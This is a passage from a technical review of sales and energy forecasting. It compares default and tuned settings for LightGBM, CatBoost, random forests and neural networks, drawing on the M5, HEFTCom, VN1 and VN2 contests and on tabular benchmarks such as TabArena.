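Later evidence also favours methods other than boosted trees for forecasting ranges. Damato and colleagues compared probabilistic forecasts on more than 40,000 intermittent series from five data sets. TiDE, a small feedforward network, was the most accurate global model and also beat the local statistical models. Boosted trees did well on single-number forecasts, but their probabilistic versions were less effective.

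## Untuned models on the M5 data

The prize-winning M5 teams had up to four months to work on their entries, so their scores are a poor guide to how a model performs with few changes. Other results on the same data are a better guide. Januschowski and colleagues ran two neural networks at default settings, the organizers ran basic random forests and networks as benchmarks, and several entrants published short LightGBM solutions. Januschowski and colleagues used the quantile loss on the 30,490 product-store series, while the others used WRMSSE, the contest's score across all 12 levels, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

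### Two neural networks at their defaults

Januschowski and colleagues ran DeepAR and MQCNN from GluonTS, an open-source package of neural forecasting models, at the package's defaults. They then reran DeepAR, changing only the output distribution from Student-t to negative binomial. The table shows the quantile loss for six of the nine quantiles and the average of all nine. The last column gives the results of the winner of M5's uncertainty track.

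| Quantile | DeepAR, default (Student-t) | DeepAR, negative binomial | MQCNN, default | Contest winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 16.5% | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| 50% | 0.766 | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.698 |
| 75% | 0.821 | 0.699 | 0.709 | 0.687 |
| 97.5% | 0.430 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.182 |
| 99.5% | 0.310 | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.055 |
| Average of nine | 0.440 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.336 |

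DeepAR's average loss at default settings was 31% above the winner's. The one change reduced the gap to 3%, and MQCNN was 4% above the winner with no changes. Neural defaults can therefore be fine or poor depending on the model, and a forecaster who tried only DeepAR might have given up on networks too early. A trial on the last 28 days of known sales would probably have exposed the problem.

On the product-store series, MQCNN scored better than three of the four teams that came second to fifth in the uncertainty track. But those teams had to forecast all 12 aggregation levels, while the networks' scores cover only the lowest one. Januschowski and colleagues also ran the networks after the contest, when the outcomes were public.

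The article argues that trees have better defaults than networks, but the test doesn't include a tree ensemble at default settings. LightGBM doesn't forecast quantiles by default, so it could not have been included at those settings. A user would need nine LightGBM models, one for each quantile, whereas one DeepAR or MQCNN model forecasts all nine.

### Why the output distribution matters

Ohori (2020) reports in *M5 Forecasting 参加報告 / 143rd place solution of M5 Forecasting Accuracy* that 67% of the daily sales figures for single products in single stores in the M5 data are zeros, including the days before a product went on sale.

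Suppose a product sells half a unit a day on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. A negative binomial distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives a 71% chance of no sales, an 18% chance of one unit and a 7% chance of two. Its 97.5% quantile is 3 units and its 99.5% quantile is 5. A Student-t distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and three degrees of freedom (which makes its tails heavy), gives a 22% chance of negative sales. Its 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles are lower, at 2.3 and 3.9 units. Because the distribution is symmetric, some of the probability that should be in the long upper tail falls on impossible values below zero.

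Training can make the mismatch worse. DeepAR learns by raising the probability it assigns to the observed sales. With a continuous distribution, this means raising the height of the curve at those values, which has no upper limit. If most days have exactly zero sales, the network can raise it by concentrating the curve in a tall spike near zero, which leaves too little probability for days with sales. With the negative binomial, the probability of zero cannot exceed 1, so the network has much less to gain from doing this.

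The scores are consistent with this explanation. Nearly 90% of the improvement from changing the distribution came from the four quantiles above the median. At the 99.5% quantile, a forecast that is too high adds very little to the loss. If such forecasts alone had caused the default DeepAR's loss of 0.310, they would have averaged about 30 times actual sales. A symmetric curve that wide would have had a similar loss at the 0.5% quantile, where the loss was only 0.023. So most of the loss at the 99.5% quantile probably came from days when sales exceeded the forecast. A shop that set its safety stock from these forecasts would run out more often than it planned.

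(These figures assume that the loss is scaled in the usual way, by doubling it and dividing by total sales. The table fits that assumption. Forecasting zero for every product would then score exactly 0.010 at the 0.5% quantile, the same as the winner and MQCNN. The default DeepAR did worse than that.)

A default loss function can suit sales data just as badly. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source forecasting libraries, describes a comparison on M5 data with fixed, untuned settings. NHITS, a neural network derived from N-BEATS, keeps its default loss, the mean absolute error. That loss favors forecasts of zero for slow sellers, which is why the M5 organizers avoided it. According to *The Nixtlaverse*, skipping tuning penalizes methods whose defaults are weak on intermittent retail data. LightGBM's default loss, squared error, does not have this problem.

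### Random forests that saw only recent sales

Makridakis and colleagues included two random forests and two small neural networks among M5's 24 benchmarks. The local random forest method trained a separate forest for each of the 30,490 product-store series. Each row held the sales of the previous 14 days, and the target was the next day's sales. The forests had no columns for prices, holidays or the day of the week.

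Each forest had 500 unpruned trees and tried four randomly chosen columns at each split. The organizers used R's randomForest package, and both numbers match its defaults for a table with 14 columns, so this benchmark is very close to a random forest at default settings.

The global version was a single forest for all the series. The organizers trained it on three randomly chosen windows from each series, about 91,000 rows in total, or less than 0.2% of those available. They also added one column for how much each product's non-zero sales vary and another for the average number of days between those sales.

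The networks had the same kinds of input. The local one had 14 input nodes, one hidden layer of 28 nodes and one output. The organizers scaled the sales to between 0 and 1, trained 10 networks per series from different random starting weights, and took the median of their forecasts. All four models forecast only one day ahead, and the organizers used that forecast for all 28 days.

| Method | Total sales | Store-department | Product-store | All 12 levels |
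|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one per series | 0.960 | 1.057 | 0.940 | 1.010 |
| Random forest, global | 1.062 | 1.089 | 0.932 | 1.065 |
| Neural networks, one set per series | 0.892 | 1.026 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| Neural network, global | 0.882 | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.921 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| Best benchmark | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |

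Both forests were less accurate overall than simple exponential smoothing. All four models were much less accurate than the best benchmark, an automatically chosen form of exponential smoothing that can follow the weekly pattern.

The flat forecast probably explains most of the gap. Suppose a chain sells 50,000 units on each weekend day and 35,000 on each weekday. A flat forecast at the average, about 39,300, is 10,700 too low on weekend days and 4,300 too high on weekdays. Simple exponential smoothing also forecasts a flat line, and its error on total sales was close to the local forest's. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales, had a much lower error. For a single product in a single store, random variation hides most of the weekly pattern, so a flat forecast adds little error. At that level the global forest tied with simple exponential smoothing and was only 2% behind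 the best benchmark.

More trees did not make up for the missing information. The local forests had about 15 million trees in total. Wellens, Udenio and Boute, in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, count 660,000 in the winning M5 entry, which had about half the error of the local forests.

Pooling the series did not help much either. The global network was about 2% better than the local ones. The global forest was slightly better than the local forests on single products but 11% worse on total sales, so it was worse overall. Its product errors probably had the same sign more often and so added up in the totals. But this is a weak test of pooling because the global forest was trained on so few rows.

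The organizers' statistical benchmarks provide a cleaner test of how much extra information helps. The organizers forecast total sales with exponential smoothing and split the forecast among the products by recent share. They then repeated this with two extra columns, one for the number of states that allowed food-benefit purchases that day and one for whether the day had a special event. The overall error fell from 0.720 to 0.679, and the error on total sales fell from 0.470 to 0.350. Adding the columns to ARIMA cut its overall error from 0.796 to 0.691. Scores at the product-store level hardly changed in either case. The organizers didn't try the columns in their forests, so it is unclear how much a forest would have gained.

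### Short LightGBM solutions

Januschowski and colleagues' main example of how good tree defaults are is the 59th-placed entry in the accuracy track, which they describe as LightGBM with minimal feature engineering. It finished just outside the top 1% of teams. The 50th-placed team scored 0.576, and 106 teams beat exponential smoothing by more than 10%, so the 59th entry's error was between 10% and 14% below that benchmark. However, the description doesn't cover hyperparameters, which could have been carefully chosen, so it does not establish that the entry used untouched defaults.

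A public solution by btrotta, in *Kaggle M5 competition*, is better documented. It takes fewer than 300 lines of code and finished in the top 4%, or the top 3% according to the project's title. It uses direct forecasting, with a separate LightGBM model for each of the 28 days. The columns are mostly common sense:

- The day of the week, the month, the store, the department, and whether the state allowed food-benefit purchases that day.
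- The price relative to one and two weeks earlier, and the number of days since the product first sold in that store.
- Average sales over the last 7, 14 and 28 days, sales on each of the last seven days, and long-term averages and variances, including separate ones for each day of the week. The code calculates all of these for the product in that store, for the product across all stores, and for the whole department in that store.
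- An adjustment for each product and holiday, based on how much sales usually change in the week before the holiday and on the day itself.

btrotta also chose the training rows carefully, removing the days before a product's first sale in a store because almost no new products appeared in the forecast period. The averages use three years of data, but the models train on only one year, excluding December because of Christmas.

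The loss was squared error, LightGBM's default. btrotta thought WRMSSE was noisy, since chance fluctuations in a short sales history can change a product's weight a lot, and that optimizing for it would cause overfitting. The project's description does not give the learning rate, the number of trees or their size, so the loss is the only setting it shows to be at its default.

btrotta also left out the "magic" multipliers that other entrants used. During the contest, entrants found that multiplying every forecast by 1.04 greatly improved their scores on the public leaderboard. On the final 28 days, according to Ohori, the multiplier that helped was 0.955. Ohori puts both down to unusual sales in the leaderboard period, which included Pentecost, a holiday missing from the contest's calendar. An entrant who kept the first multiplier would have raised forecasts that were already too high.

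Other simple LightGBM entries did much worse. The entry in *kaggle m5 accuracy final blog* (2020) added nine columns: sales 7 and 28 days earlier, four moving averages based on those lags, and three calendar columns. It used a Poisson loss, a learning rate of 0.075 and 2,500 trees (the default is 100), and came 645th. *Walmart Sales Time-Series Modeling* (2020) describes a first Kaggle entry with fairly simple features that finished in the 58th percentile, or roughly 2,300th. The seasonal naive forecast was beaten by 1,972 teams, so this entry was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales.

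Ohori's team put more work into its entry. Four colleagues built 107 columns and tuned the settings by hand, testing them on three 28-day periods. Their final model, which came 143rd, had 512 leaves per tree instead of the default 31, at least 1,500 rows per leaf instead of 20, a learning rate of 0.03, 875 trees and the Tweedie loss.

| Entry | Place | Inputs | Error compared with the best benchmark |
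|---|---|---|---|
| 59th place | 59th | Minimal features | 10–14% lower |
| Ohori's team | 143rd | 107 columns | 5–10% lower |
| btrotta | Top 3–4% | Prices, calendar, and sales averages at three levels | More than 5% lower |
| *kaggle m5 accuracy final blog* | 645th | Nine added columns | Higher |
| *Walmart Sales Time-Series Modeling* | About 2,300th | Fairly simple features | Higher |

All of these entries used LightGBM, so the software alone does not explain why only some beat the benchmark. btrotta's code and the 645th-placed entry differ most clearly in their columns. btrotta's columns include average sales for the department and for the product across all stores, which are steadier than the sales of one product in one store. These averages also make pooling more useful, because the model can learn from other series and each row also contains information about their recent sales. The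 645th-placed entry added only dates and the lags and averages of each series' own sales. But the two entries differ in other ways too, including the loss and possibly the use of a multiplier, and neither entrant tested the changes one at a time.

Tuning seems to have mattered less than the choice of input columns. Ohori's hand-tuned model finished in about the same range as btrotta's much shorter solution. Even the contest winner did little tuning, according to Wellens and colleagues. The winner adapted a popular public notebook and left most hyperparameters the same across models. Wellens and colleagues conclude that LightGBM does well without extensive tuning. However, the notebook used settings that another entrant had already chosen for the M5 data, not LightGBM's defaults.

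## Forecasting contests since M5

LightGBM entries dominated the top ranks of M5, but M5 used only one retailer's data. Four later contests with documented winners cover online sales, groceries, renewable power and electricity prices. Tree ensembles won three of them, alone or combined with statistical methods, and a recurrent neural network won the fourth. In the three contests with the fullest records, the winners treated hyperparameters very differently.

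| Contest | Series | Forecast | Information besides past values | Winning method | Winner's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEFTCom (2024) | Output of one wind farm and one region's solar panels, half-hourly | Next day | Weather forecasts, outage notices | CatBoost, combined by linear regression | Defaults except the number of trees |
| VN1 (2024) | Over 15,000 products by location, weekly | 13 weeks | Past prices | LightGBM, ARIMA and a seasonal index | No tuning time reported |
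| VN2 (2025) | 599 products by store, weekly | 3 weeks | Stock availability, store and product details | CatBoost | Tuned, 100 trials per horizon |

### Wind and solar power: CatBoost close to its defaults

The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition (HEFTCom) asked teams to forecast the combined output of Hornsea 1, a British offshore wind farm, and the solar panels of East England. It ran live from February to May 2024, and teams submitted forecasts each morning for the next day, before the outcomes were known. For each half hour, they submitted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, which the organizers scored with the quantile loss. The organizers, Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), report in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* that 66 teams took part and 24 finished.

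The winning team, SVK, trained separate CatBoost models for wind and solar with each of three weather forecasts. CatBoost has a loss that covers several quantiles at once, so SVK did not need a model for each quantile, as it would have with LightGBM. A linear regression for each quantile then combined the 27 predictions from the three weather sources. SVK then added the wind and solar quantiles. This sum is exact only if wind and solar output rise and fall together, but correcting for their actual correlation helped very little.

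SVK tuned only the number of boosting rounds and left every other hyperparameter at its default. This is much better evidence for default settings than anything from M5. The number of rounds is the sensible one to tune, since it can make up for a default learning rate that is too high or too low for the data.

SVK also added a Norwegian weather forecast to the two that the organizers supplied, and reported that this cut its loss by 8% in a test on 2023 data. It won by a smaller margin, with an average loss of 22.18 megawatt-hours against 23.18 for the second-placed team, UI BUD, which used no extra weather data. *A Hybrid Strategy* describes a student entry that came fourth using gradient-boosted trees and only the supplied data.

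The team's paper, *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025), notes that boosted trees also did well in the energy contests of 2014 and 2017.

Most teams used boosted trees, along with feature selection, tuning and combinations of models, yet the losses of the 24 finishers ranged from 22 to 55. Browell and colleagues attributed the differences to implementation. The top teams, for example, chose features by testing them on held-out data, while lower-ranked teams relied on exploratory analysis.

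One of the hardest problems, unrelated to hyperparameters, was a cable fault in January 2024 that limited how much power the wind farm could export. The training data contained no similar period. SVK capped its wind forecasts at the capacity given in public outage notices, so a forecast of 1,000 megawatts became 800 if the cable could carry only 800. Teams that had trained one model on total output found it harder to adapt because they had no separate wind forecast to cap.

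### Neural networks in the energy contests

The third-placed HEFTCom team, Rnt, was unusual among the top ten in using no trees. Its own AI weather models took in readings from weather stations, radar and satellite images as well as conventional weather forecasts. Rnt fed the internal representations of these models (embeddings, like those the Rossmann network learned for stores) into further networks that predicted wind and solar output. Its loss was 11% higher than SVK's.

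Rnt used radar and satellite images, which do not come as a table of meaningful columns but which a network can learn to summarize. The tree-based teams started from weather forecasts that someone else had already reduced to wind speeds and other figures. Few forecasters have their own weather models, so most cannot take Rnt's approach.

In a parallel contest, teams sold the forecast power on a simulated version of the British electricity market. Rnt came second, ahead of UI BUD, although its forecasts were less accurate than UI BUD's and it mostly offered its median forecast. Browell and colleagues suggest that its unusual method helped. When most forecasters overestimate the wind, the market runs short and covering a shortfall becomes expensive. A team whose errors differ from everyone else's is less likely to be short at those times.

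A neural network won outright in a 2024 challenge to forecast the next day's electricity prices, with data from the Californian utility PG&E. The organizers, Aziz Ezzat, Mansouri and colleagues, note in *IISE PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge 2024* (2024) that traditional statistical methods are still widespread in the industry and that few studies have benchmarked them against newer ones. The winning entry was an early version of the method in *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction* (2025). The method combines an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with online learning, which keeps adjusting the network's weights as new data arrive. This makes sense for prices because market conditions change. But the win does not show how much of the benefit came from the network and how much from the updating, and a forecaster could also retrain trees every day.

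### Retail sales: LightGBM again, usually in a blend

In retail, the M5 pattern largely held. In the VN1 contest, which ran in September and October 2024, more than 250 individuals and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for several online sellers. They had three and a half years of weekly sales and prices, but no data on promotions or stock. After a practice round with feedback, each entrant submitted a single set of forecasts for January to March 2024. The organizer, Nicolas Vandeput, describes the methods of the top 20 in the journal Foresight (2025), mostly from what the entrants told him.

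The score adds the total absolute error to the size of the overall bias, both as a share of total sales. Suppose two products each sell 10 units and the forecasts are 13 and 9. The absolute errors add up to 4 units, or 20% of sales. The forecasts are 2 units too high in total, or 10% of sales, so the score is 30%. Forecasting zero for everything scores 200%. The bias term therefore discourages the very low forecasts that absolute error alone rewards on slow sellers.

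| Place | Method | Score | Time spent on tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | LightGBM, ARIMA and a seasonal index | 46.4% | None reported |
| 2nd | Recursive and direct LightGBM, theta | 46.6% | 2 hours |
| 3rd | LightGBM and MFLES | 47.6% | 50 hours |
| 4th | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 47.7% | 10 hours |
| 5th | LightGBM and TimesFM | 48.1% | 2 hours |
| 7th | LightGBM | 49.9% | 25 minutes |
| 8th | LightGBM | 49.9% | 100 hours |
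| 12th | Last value repeated | 50.7% | 9 minutes |
| 13th | Convolutional network | 51.0% | 15 minutes |
| 18th | LightGBM | 51.9% | 1 minute |
| Benchmark | 12-week moving average | 80.5% | – |

(MFLES builds a forecast by boosting simple trend and seasonal components. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is a neural network, and TimesFM is a pretrained one.)

LightGBM appears in 14 of the top 20 VN1 entries, but only six used it alone, and the best of those came seventh. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, also used alone, beat all six. VN1 is therefore good evidence for using LightGBM in a blend, but weak evidence that LightGBM alone beats a well-tuned network. LightGBM's popularity also inflates the count, as it did in M5. Vandeput notes that entrants have little time and will reuse a good public notebook if someone shares one early.

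The most surprising result was that an entrant who repeated the last week's sales finished twelfth. The contest's timing explains much of this. The history ended on 1 January, so a 12-week moving average was inflated by year-end sales and forecast far too much for the following quarter. The last value overforecast by less. Vandeput thinks the last-value forecast would probably have lost its advantage over the moving average if the test had come a few weeks later. He also accepts that scoring a single period leaves room for luck, which matters when the top two are only 0.2 points apart.

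Tuning time had little visible connection with rank. The seventh- and eighth-placed entrants both used LightGBM and scored 49.9%, although one spent 25 minutes on tuning and the other 100 hours. The eighth-placed entrant also averaged 30 runs of the model. According to Foresight, some entrants kept their library's default values, and for some models this hardly reduced accuracy. Vandeput concludes that input columns seem to matter more than hyperparameters.

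However, the article does not identify the entries that used defaults, so readers cannot compare their scores with those of the tuned entries. Vandeput also says that none of the top entrants got lucky with a model that worked by default. They tested several methods on past data and kept the best, which is a form of tuning even if the hyperparameters stay the same.

### Pretrained models in VN1

VN1's rules required fully open-source solutions. That allowed pretrained models with public code and weights, such as TimesFM, but excluded TimeGPT, which its maker, Nixtla, offers only through an online service.

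The best official result for an entry with a pretrained model was fifth place. According to its documentation, *VN1 Sales Forecast*, TimesFM was one of 12 candidate models for a blend, with weights chosen to minimize the contest score. The entry then replaced the blend with zero for products with no sales in the last 12 months and with the seasonal naive forecast for strongly seasonal ones. It also changed the forecasts of certain series by hand, although Vandeput writes that no participant reported reviewing forecasts manually. Because the entry had so many other parts, its rank is weak evidence of how well TimesFM itself forecasts.

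Two pretrained models scored better after the contest, when the outcomes were public. Nixtla's *VN1 Forecasting Competition* reports a score of 0.4651 for TimeGPT, between the winner's 0.4637 and the runner-up's 0.4657. Nixtla did not train the model on the contest data or give it prices. *Achieving 1st Place in the VN1 Forecasting Competition with Fine-Tuned Moirai Model* reports 0.4629 for Moirai, a pretrained model from Salesforce, after further training on the contest data.

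Neither was an official entry, despite the second title. Contest entrants had to commit to one forecast without seeing the score, whereas anyone working afterwards can try several versions and publish the best. Moirai beat the winner by under 0.2%, a lead small enough that such a choice could explain it. Still, both results are impressive for how little effort they took. To prepare the data, Nixtla only rearranged the table and removed the zeros before each product's first sale, while the top five entrants built feature columns or combined models.

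### VN2: tuned trees and the cost of stock

The 2025 VN2 contest scored entrants' inventory orders instead of their forecasts. Each week for six weeks, entrants decided how much of each product to order for each store. Each unit of lost sales cost €1, and each unit left in stock at the end of a week cost €0.20. Stock ordered at the end of week 1, for example, went on sale at the start of week 4, so entrants needed forecasts for three weeks ahead.

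The winning entry, described in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026), used one CatBoost model, trained on all 599 series, for each of the three weeks. An automated search tried 100 combinations of settings per model, including tree depth, learning rate and the penalty on leaf values. Szabłowski chose CatBoost after comparing it with a random forest and LightGBM, giving each the same columns and a similar tuning budget. The report does not include the scores from that comparison or any results for the model at its default settings.

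Much of the work went into handling sales lost to stockouts. About 11% of the weekly records were stockouts, all with zero sales. Suppose a product sells 10, 12, 0 and 11 units, and the zero is a stockout. Its average is 8.25 with the zero and 11 without it, so treating the zero as actual demand leads to orders that are too small. Szabłowski treated these weeks as missing.

CatBoost can handle missing values on its own, but Szabłowski filled the gaps in the history columns with medians. The gaps came from stockouts and from the way the columns were built, and he did not want the trees to split on them as if they were a signal about demand.

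He also divided each product's sales and lag columns by roughly its annual sales. The divisor is 106 for a product that averages 2 units a week and 4,240 for one that averages 80, so a week with double the usual sales becomes about 0.038 for both. He gave each year's rows half the weight of the next year's.

The final step turned a forecast into an order. With these costs, the standard rule is to hold enough stock to have an 83% chance of meeting demand (1/(1 + 0.2)). If demand follows a bell curve, this means stocking 0.97 standard deviations above the forecast. Szabłowski estimated the standard deviation as a constant times the square root of the forecast, and set the constant by minimizing cost on past data. If the constant is 1 and the forecast is 16 units, the target is 16 + 0.97 × 4, or about 20. With 12 units expected to be left on the shelf, the order is 8.

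The total cost was 13.2% below that of the organizers' benchmark, which combined a seasonally adjusted moving average with a rule to hold four weeks of stock. The benchmark had both a simpler forecast and a cruder ordering rule, so the 13.2% does not isolate the trees' contribution. Running the moving average through Szabłowski's ordering rule would separate the effect of the forecast from that of the ordering rule.

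## Default against tuned settings in controlled tests

Contest entries differ in their input columns, loss functions and models as well as their settings, so contest results cannot show how much accuracy a forecaster loses by keeping the defaults. A controlled test changes only the settings. Most such tests use general tabular tasks, such as predicting house prices or which bank customers will leave, rather than time series.

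### Seven ways to choose LightGBM's settings

Koster and Sigrist compared seven ways of choosing the settings for LightGBM's boosting algorithm. Of their 59 data sets, 36 had a numeric outcome and 23 had a yes/no outcome. They split each data set into fifths and tested on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. They held out part of the training rows to choose the settings.

The first method kept the defaults. The full grid tried every combination of short lists of values for four settings, 135 in all. Random search drew 135 combinations from longer lists covering more settings. Three other methods, SMAC, TPE and Gaussian-process search, used the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. SMAC trained a random forest to predict the error of untried combinations. Hyperband started many combinations with few trees and progressively dropped the worst.

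The gaps in the table are relative to the best of the seven methods on each data set. RMSE (root mean squared error) applies to the numeric outcomes, and log loss and accuracy to the yes/no outcomes.

| Method | Normalized RMSE | RMSE above best | Log loss above best | Accuracy below best | Average rank by RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched defaults | 0.83 | 15.4% | 22.2% | 2.9% | 6.9 |
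| Hyperband | 0.43 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 5.8 |
| Full grid | 0.35 | 6.2% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 4.5 |
| Gaussian-process search | 0.23 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Random search | 0.20 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 3.2 |
| TPE | 0.17 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 2.6 |
| SMAC | 0.11 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.4 |

The defaults came last on average on every measure. Their average rank on the 36 numeric data sets was 6.9 out of 7, so they were last on at least 32 of them. Random search, the simplest of the good methods, came within 1.3% of the best RMSE.

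These gains took many trials, and every search method did worse with fewer than about 100. Koster and Sigrist left the first 44 trials off their charts because some results were so inaccurate. Many of the early combinations were probably poor because the search ranges were wide, with learning rates from 0.001 to 1 and trees of 2 to 1,024 leaves. A forecaster who tries ten combinations from ranges like these probably won't see the gains in the table.

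### How large the gaps are

The normalized score puts data sets with different units on one scale:

normalized score = (error − best error) / (90th-percentile error − best error)

The best and 90th-percentile errors come from all the results recorded for that data set, so a score of 0 is the best result and 1 is a poor one. If the best error is 10 and the 90th-percentile error is 12, a score of 0.83 means an error of 11.66, or 17% above the best. If the 90th-percentile error is only 10.2, the same score means an error of 10.17, less than 2% above the best. The normalized score therefore shows how a method compares with the alternatives, but not whether the difference in error is large enough to matter.

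The size of the relative gap depends on the measure. If the best accuracy is 90%, an accuracy 2.9% lower in relative terms is 87.4%, and the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 12.6%, an increase of 26%. The small accuracy gap and the large log loss gap are therefore less different than they look.

Log loss also penalizes overconfidence. A model that gives a 99% probability to the wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 on that row, while one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.9. Accuracy counts both as one mistake. The RMSE gap is the most relevant of the three for a forecaster, since sales are numbers and M5 scored forecasts by squared error. A 15.4% higher RMSE means a 33% higher mean squared error.

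A few data sets can also strongly affect an average gap. TPE ranked ahead of random search on RMSE but had a larger average gap, so it must have done much worse on some data sets, even though it was usually slightly better.

### Early stopping and the 100-tree default

The default models used 100 trees. The tuned models could use up to 1,000, and early stopping set the number for each combination of settings. When Koster and Sigrist instead searched for the number of trees like any other setting, the results on the numeric data sets were clearly worse. This is probably because early stopping finds the number of trees that suits the learning rate within a single trial, while a search has to find the right combination of the two over many trials. On the yes/no data sets, however, three of the search methods did best when they searched for the number of trees.

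The 15.4% gap therefore combines two changes, a flexible number of trees and better values for the other settings. None of the seven methods used early stopping with the other settings left at their defaults, so it is unknown how much of the gap this would close on these data sets. The winners of the HEFTCom energy contest did something close to this with CatBoost, and it takes far less work than 135 trials.

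Three other features of the experiment limit what it says about forecasting:

- It compares boosted trees only with other boosted trees, so it provides no evidence about networks, which might lose even more at their defaults.
- The splits are random. The held-out rows come from the same period as the test rows, so settings that suit one tend to suit the other. A forecaster tunes on past months and uses the settings on future ones, and the best values can change in between, as the second-placed M5 entrant's loss multiplier did.
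- The data preparation removed rows with missing values and text-like columns with more than 20 categories. Sales tables often have gaps, and they can have thousands of product codes.

### Trees against networks, 2022 to 2024

The 59 data sets come from an earlier comparison of the two families, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), in which Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that trees were still ahead on average on tables with up to 10,000 training rows. In *When do neural nets outperform boosted trees on tabular data?* (2023), McElfresh and colleagues reached a similar result on a larger collection and argued for tuning CatBoost rather than trying networks.

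Both studies tuned the models, with up to 400 combinations of settings in the first and 30 in the second. But they chose the settings on a single held-out set, as Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *TabArena*, so the search could pick settings that did well by luck. When Erickson and colleagues compared this approach with averaging over eight different held-out parts, the single set made every model look worse and favored models that already average many predictions internally.

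Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, asked whether better defaults could replace tuning. For each algorithm, they searched for one fixed set of values for numeric outcomes and another for categorical outcomes that worked well across 118 data sets, then tested them on 90 others. Nobody adjusts these "tuned defaults" to the new data, so they are a careful version of the carried-over settings described earlier.

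For boosted trees, the tuned defaults were considerably more accurate than the packages' own defaults on the new data, but less accurate than the settings found by searching 50 combinations on each data set. The tuned defaults used up to 1,000 trees and trained each one on a random sample of the rows, which LightGBM and XGBoost do not do by default. Older XGBoost values from the tunability study also worked well on the new data, and beat the new ones on one of the test collections.

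Holzmüller and colleagues also built a network, RealMLP, that is meant to work without adjustment. Much of the design deals with the network problems covered earlier, such as sensitivity to the scale of the inputs. RealMLP subtracts the median from each column, divides by the range of the middle half of the values, and applies

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²)

which keeps every input between −3 and 3. Suppose a price column has a median of $3 and the middle half of its prices spans $1. A price of $5 becomes 2 after the first two steps and 1.66 after the third. A mistyped price of $300 becomes 297 and then just under 3, so it can't swamp the other inputs.

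With its tuned default settings, RealMLP performed almost as well as it did after a search of 50 combinations of settings, and it was competitive with boosted trees. But on the data sets from the 2022 study, it was worse than CatBoost for yes/no outcomes and about equal for numeric ones. Scoring models by how well they rank cases instead of by error rate also favored trees.

Holzmüller and colleagues trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and RealMLP once each at the tuned defaults and kept whichever did best on held-out rows. This was faster on average than searching 50 combinations of settings for one algorithm, and about as accurate as the best of those searches. With the older, weaker defaults, the same approach often lost to a tuned RealMLP. Good defaults therefore made it worthwhile for a forecaster with limited time to try both tree ensembles and neural networks, even without tuning either.

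### The TabArena rankings

TabArena is a public benchmark that its maintainers update as new models appear. The first version, from 2025, had 51 data sets, 16 models and up to 200 combinations of settings per model. Only 13 of the 51 tasks involve predicting a number, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to support claims that a model is the best available.

*Beyond IID* (2026) extends the benchmark to 142 data sets with between 100 and about a million training rows. In 21 of them, including the Rossmann sales data, the test rows come later in time than the training rows, although the benchmark leaves out time series forecasting in the strict sense. The search covered 25 combinations of settings per model.

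The table shows Elo ratings, which come from comparing models in pairs on each data set. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and a 100-point lead means 64%. XGBoost at default settings is assigned a rating of 1,000. The tuned and ensembled version is a weighted average of several of the combinations of settings tried.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
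| CatBoost | 1,139 | 1,189 | 1,208 |
| LightGBM | 991 | 1,149 | 1,188 |
| XGBoost | 1,000 | 1,112 | 1,138 |
| Random forest | 875 | 945 | 962 |
| TabM (network) | 1,111 | 1,169 | 1,212 |
| RealMLP (network) | 1,056 | 1,202 | 1,283 |

CatBoost was the best of these six models at default settings, with TabM close behind. Both neural networks beat the other three tree ensembles, LightGBM, XGBoost and random forest. Random forest came last, and even after tuning it did not beat any boosting package at its default settings.

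The result also depends on which networks are compared. TabM and RealMLP are recent designs whose developers chose the defaults carefully. In the 2025 rankings by Erickson and colleagues, two more ordinary feedforward networks scored 1,009 and 1,067 at default settings, against 1,206 for LightGBM and 1,229 for XGBoost. Those ratings use a different scale, on which a default random forest scores 1,000. The common advice to prefer default trees fits this older kind of network much better than it fits TabM and RealMLP.

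*Beyond IID* also uses "default" differently. For each model, it averages several versions trained on different parts of the data, with early stopping where the software supports it. This is a stronger starting point than a single LightGBM model with 100 trees, and it answers part of the question that Koster and Sigrist left open. Even with averaging and early stopping, tuning helped LightGBM more than it helped any of the other seven non-pretrained algorithms.

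The reductions in error were smaller, however. On average, the best method on each data set had an error 17.7% below default LightGBM's and 13.3% below tuned LightGBM's. If the best error is 100, the default's is roughly 122 and the tuned version's 115, so tuning removed about 5% of the error. By the same calculation, tuning removed only 1.5% of CatBoost's error. In Koster and Sigrist's experiment, switching from the defaults to the best method removed about 13% of the RMSE. The two sets of figures come from different data and error measures, but fold averaging and early stopping probably explain some of the difference.

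The tuned and ensembled RealMLP had the best average rank on the 21 time-ordered data sets. This result favors networks only when their users can do the tuning. In a test on data sets with time order or grouped rows, LightGBM did significantly better when its settings were chosen using held-out blocks of time or held-out groups rather than random rows. Forecasters can do the same by tuning on several past periods.

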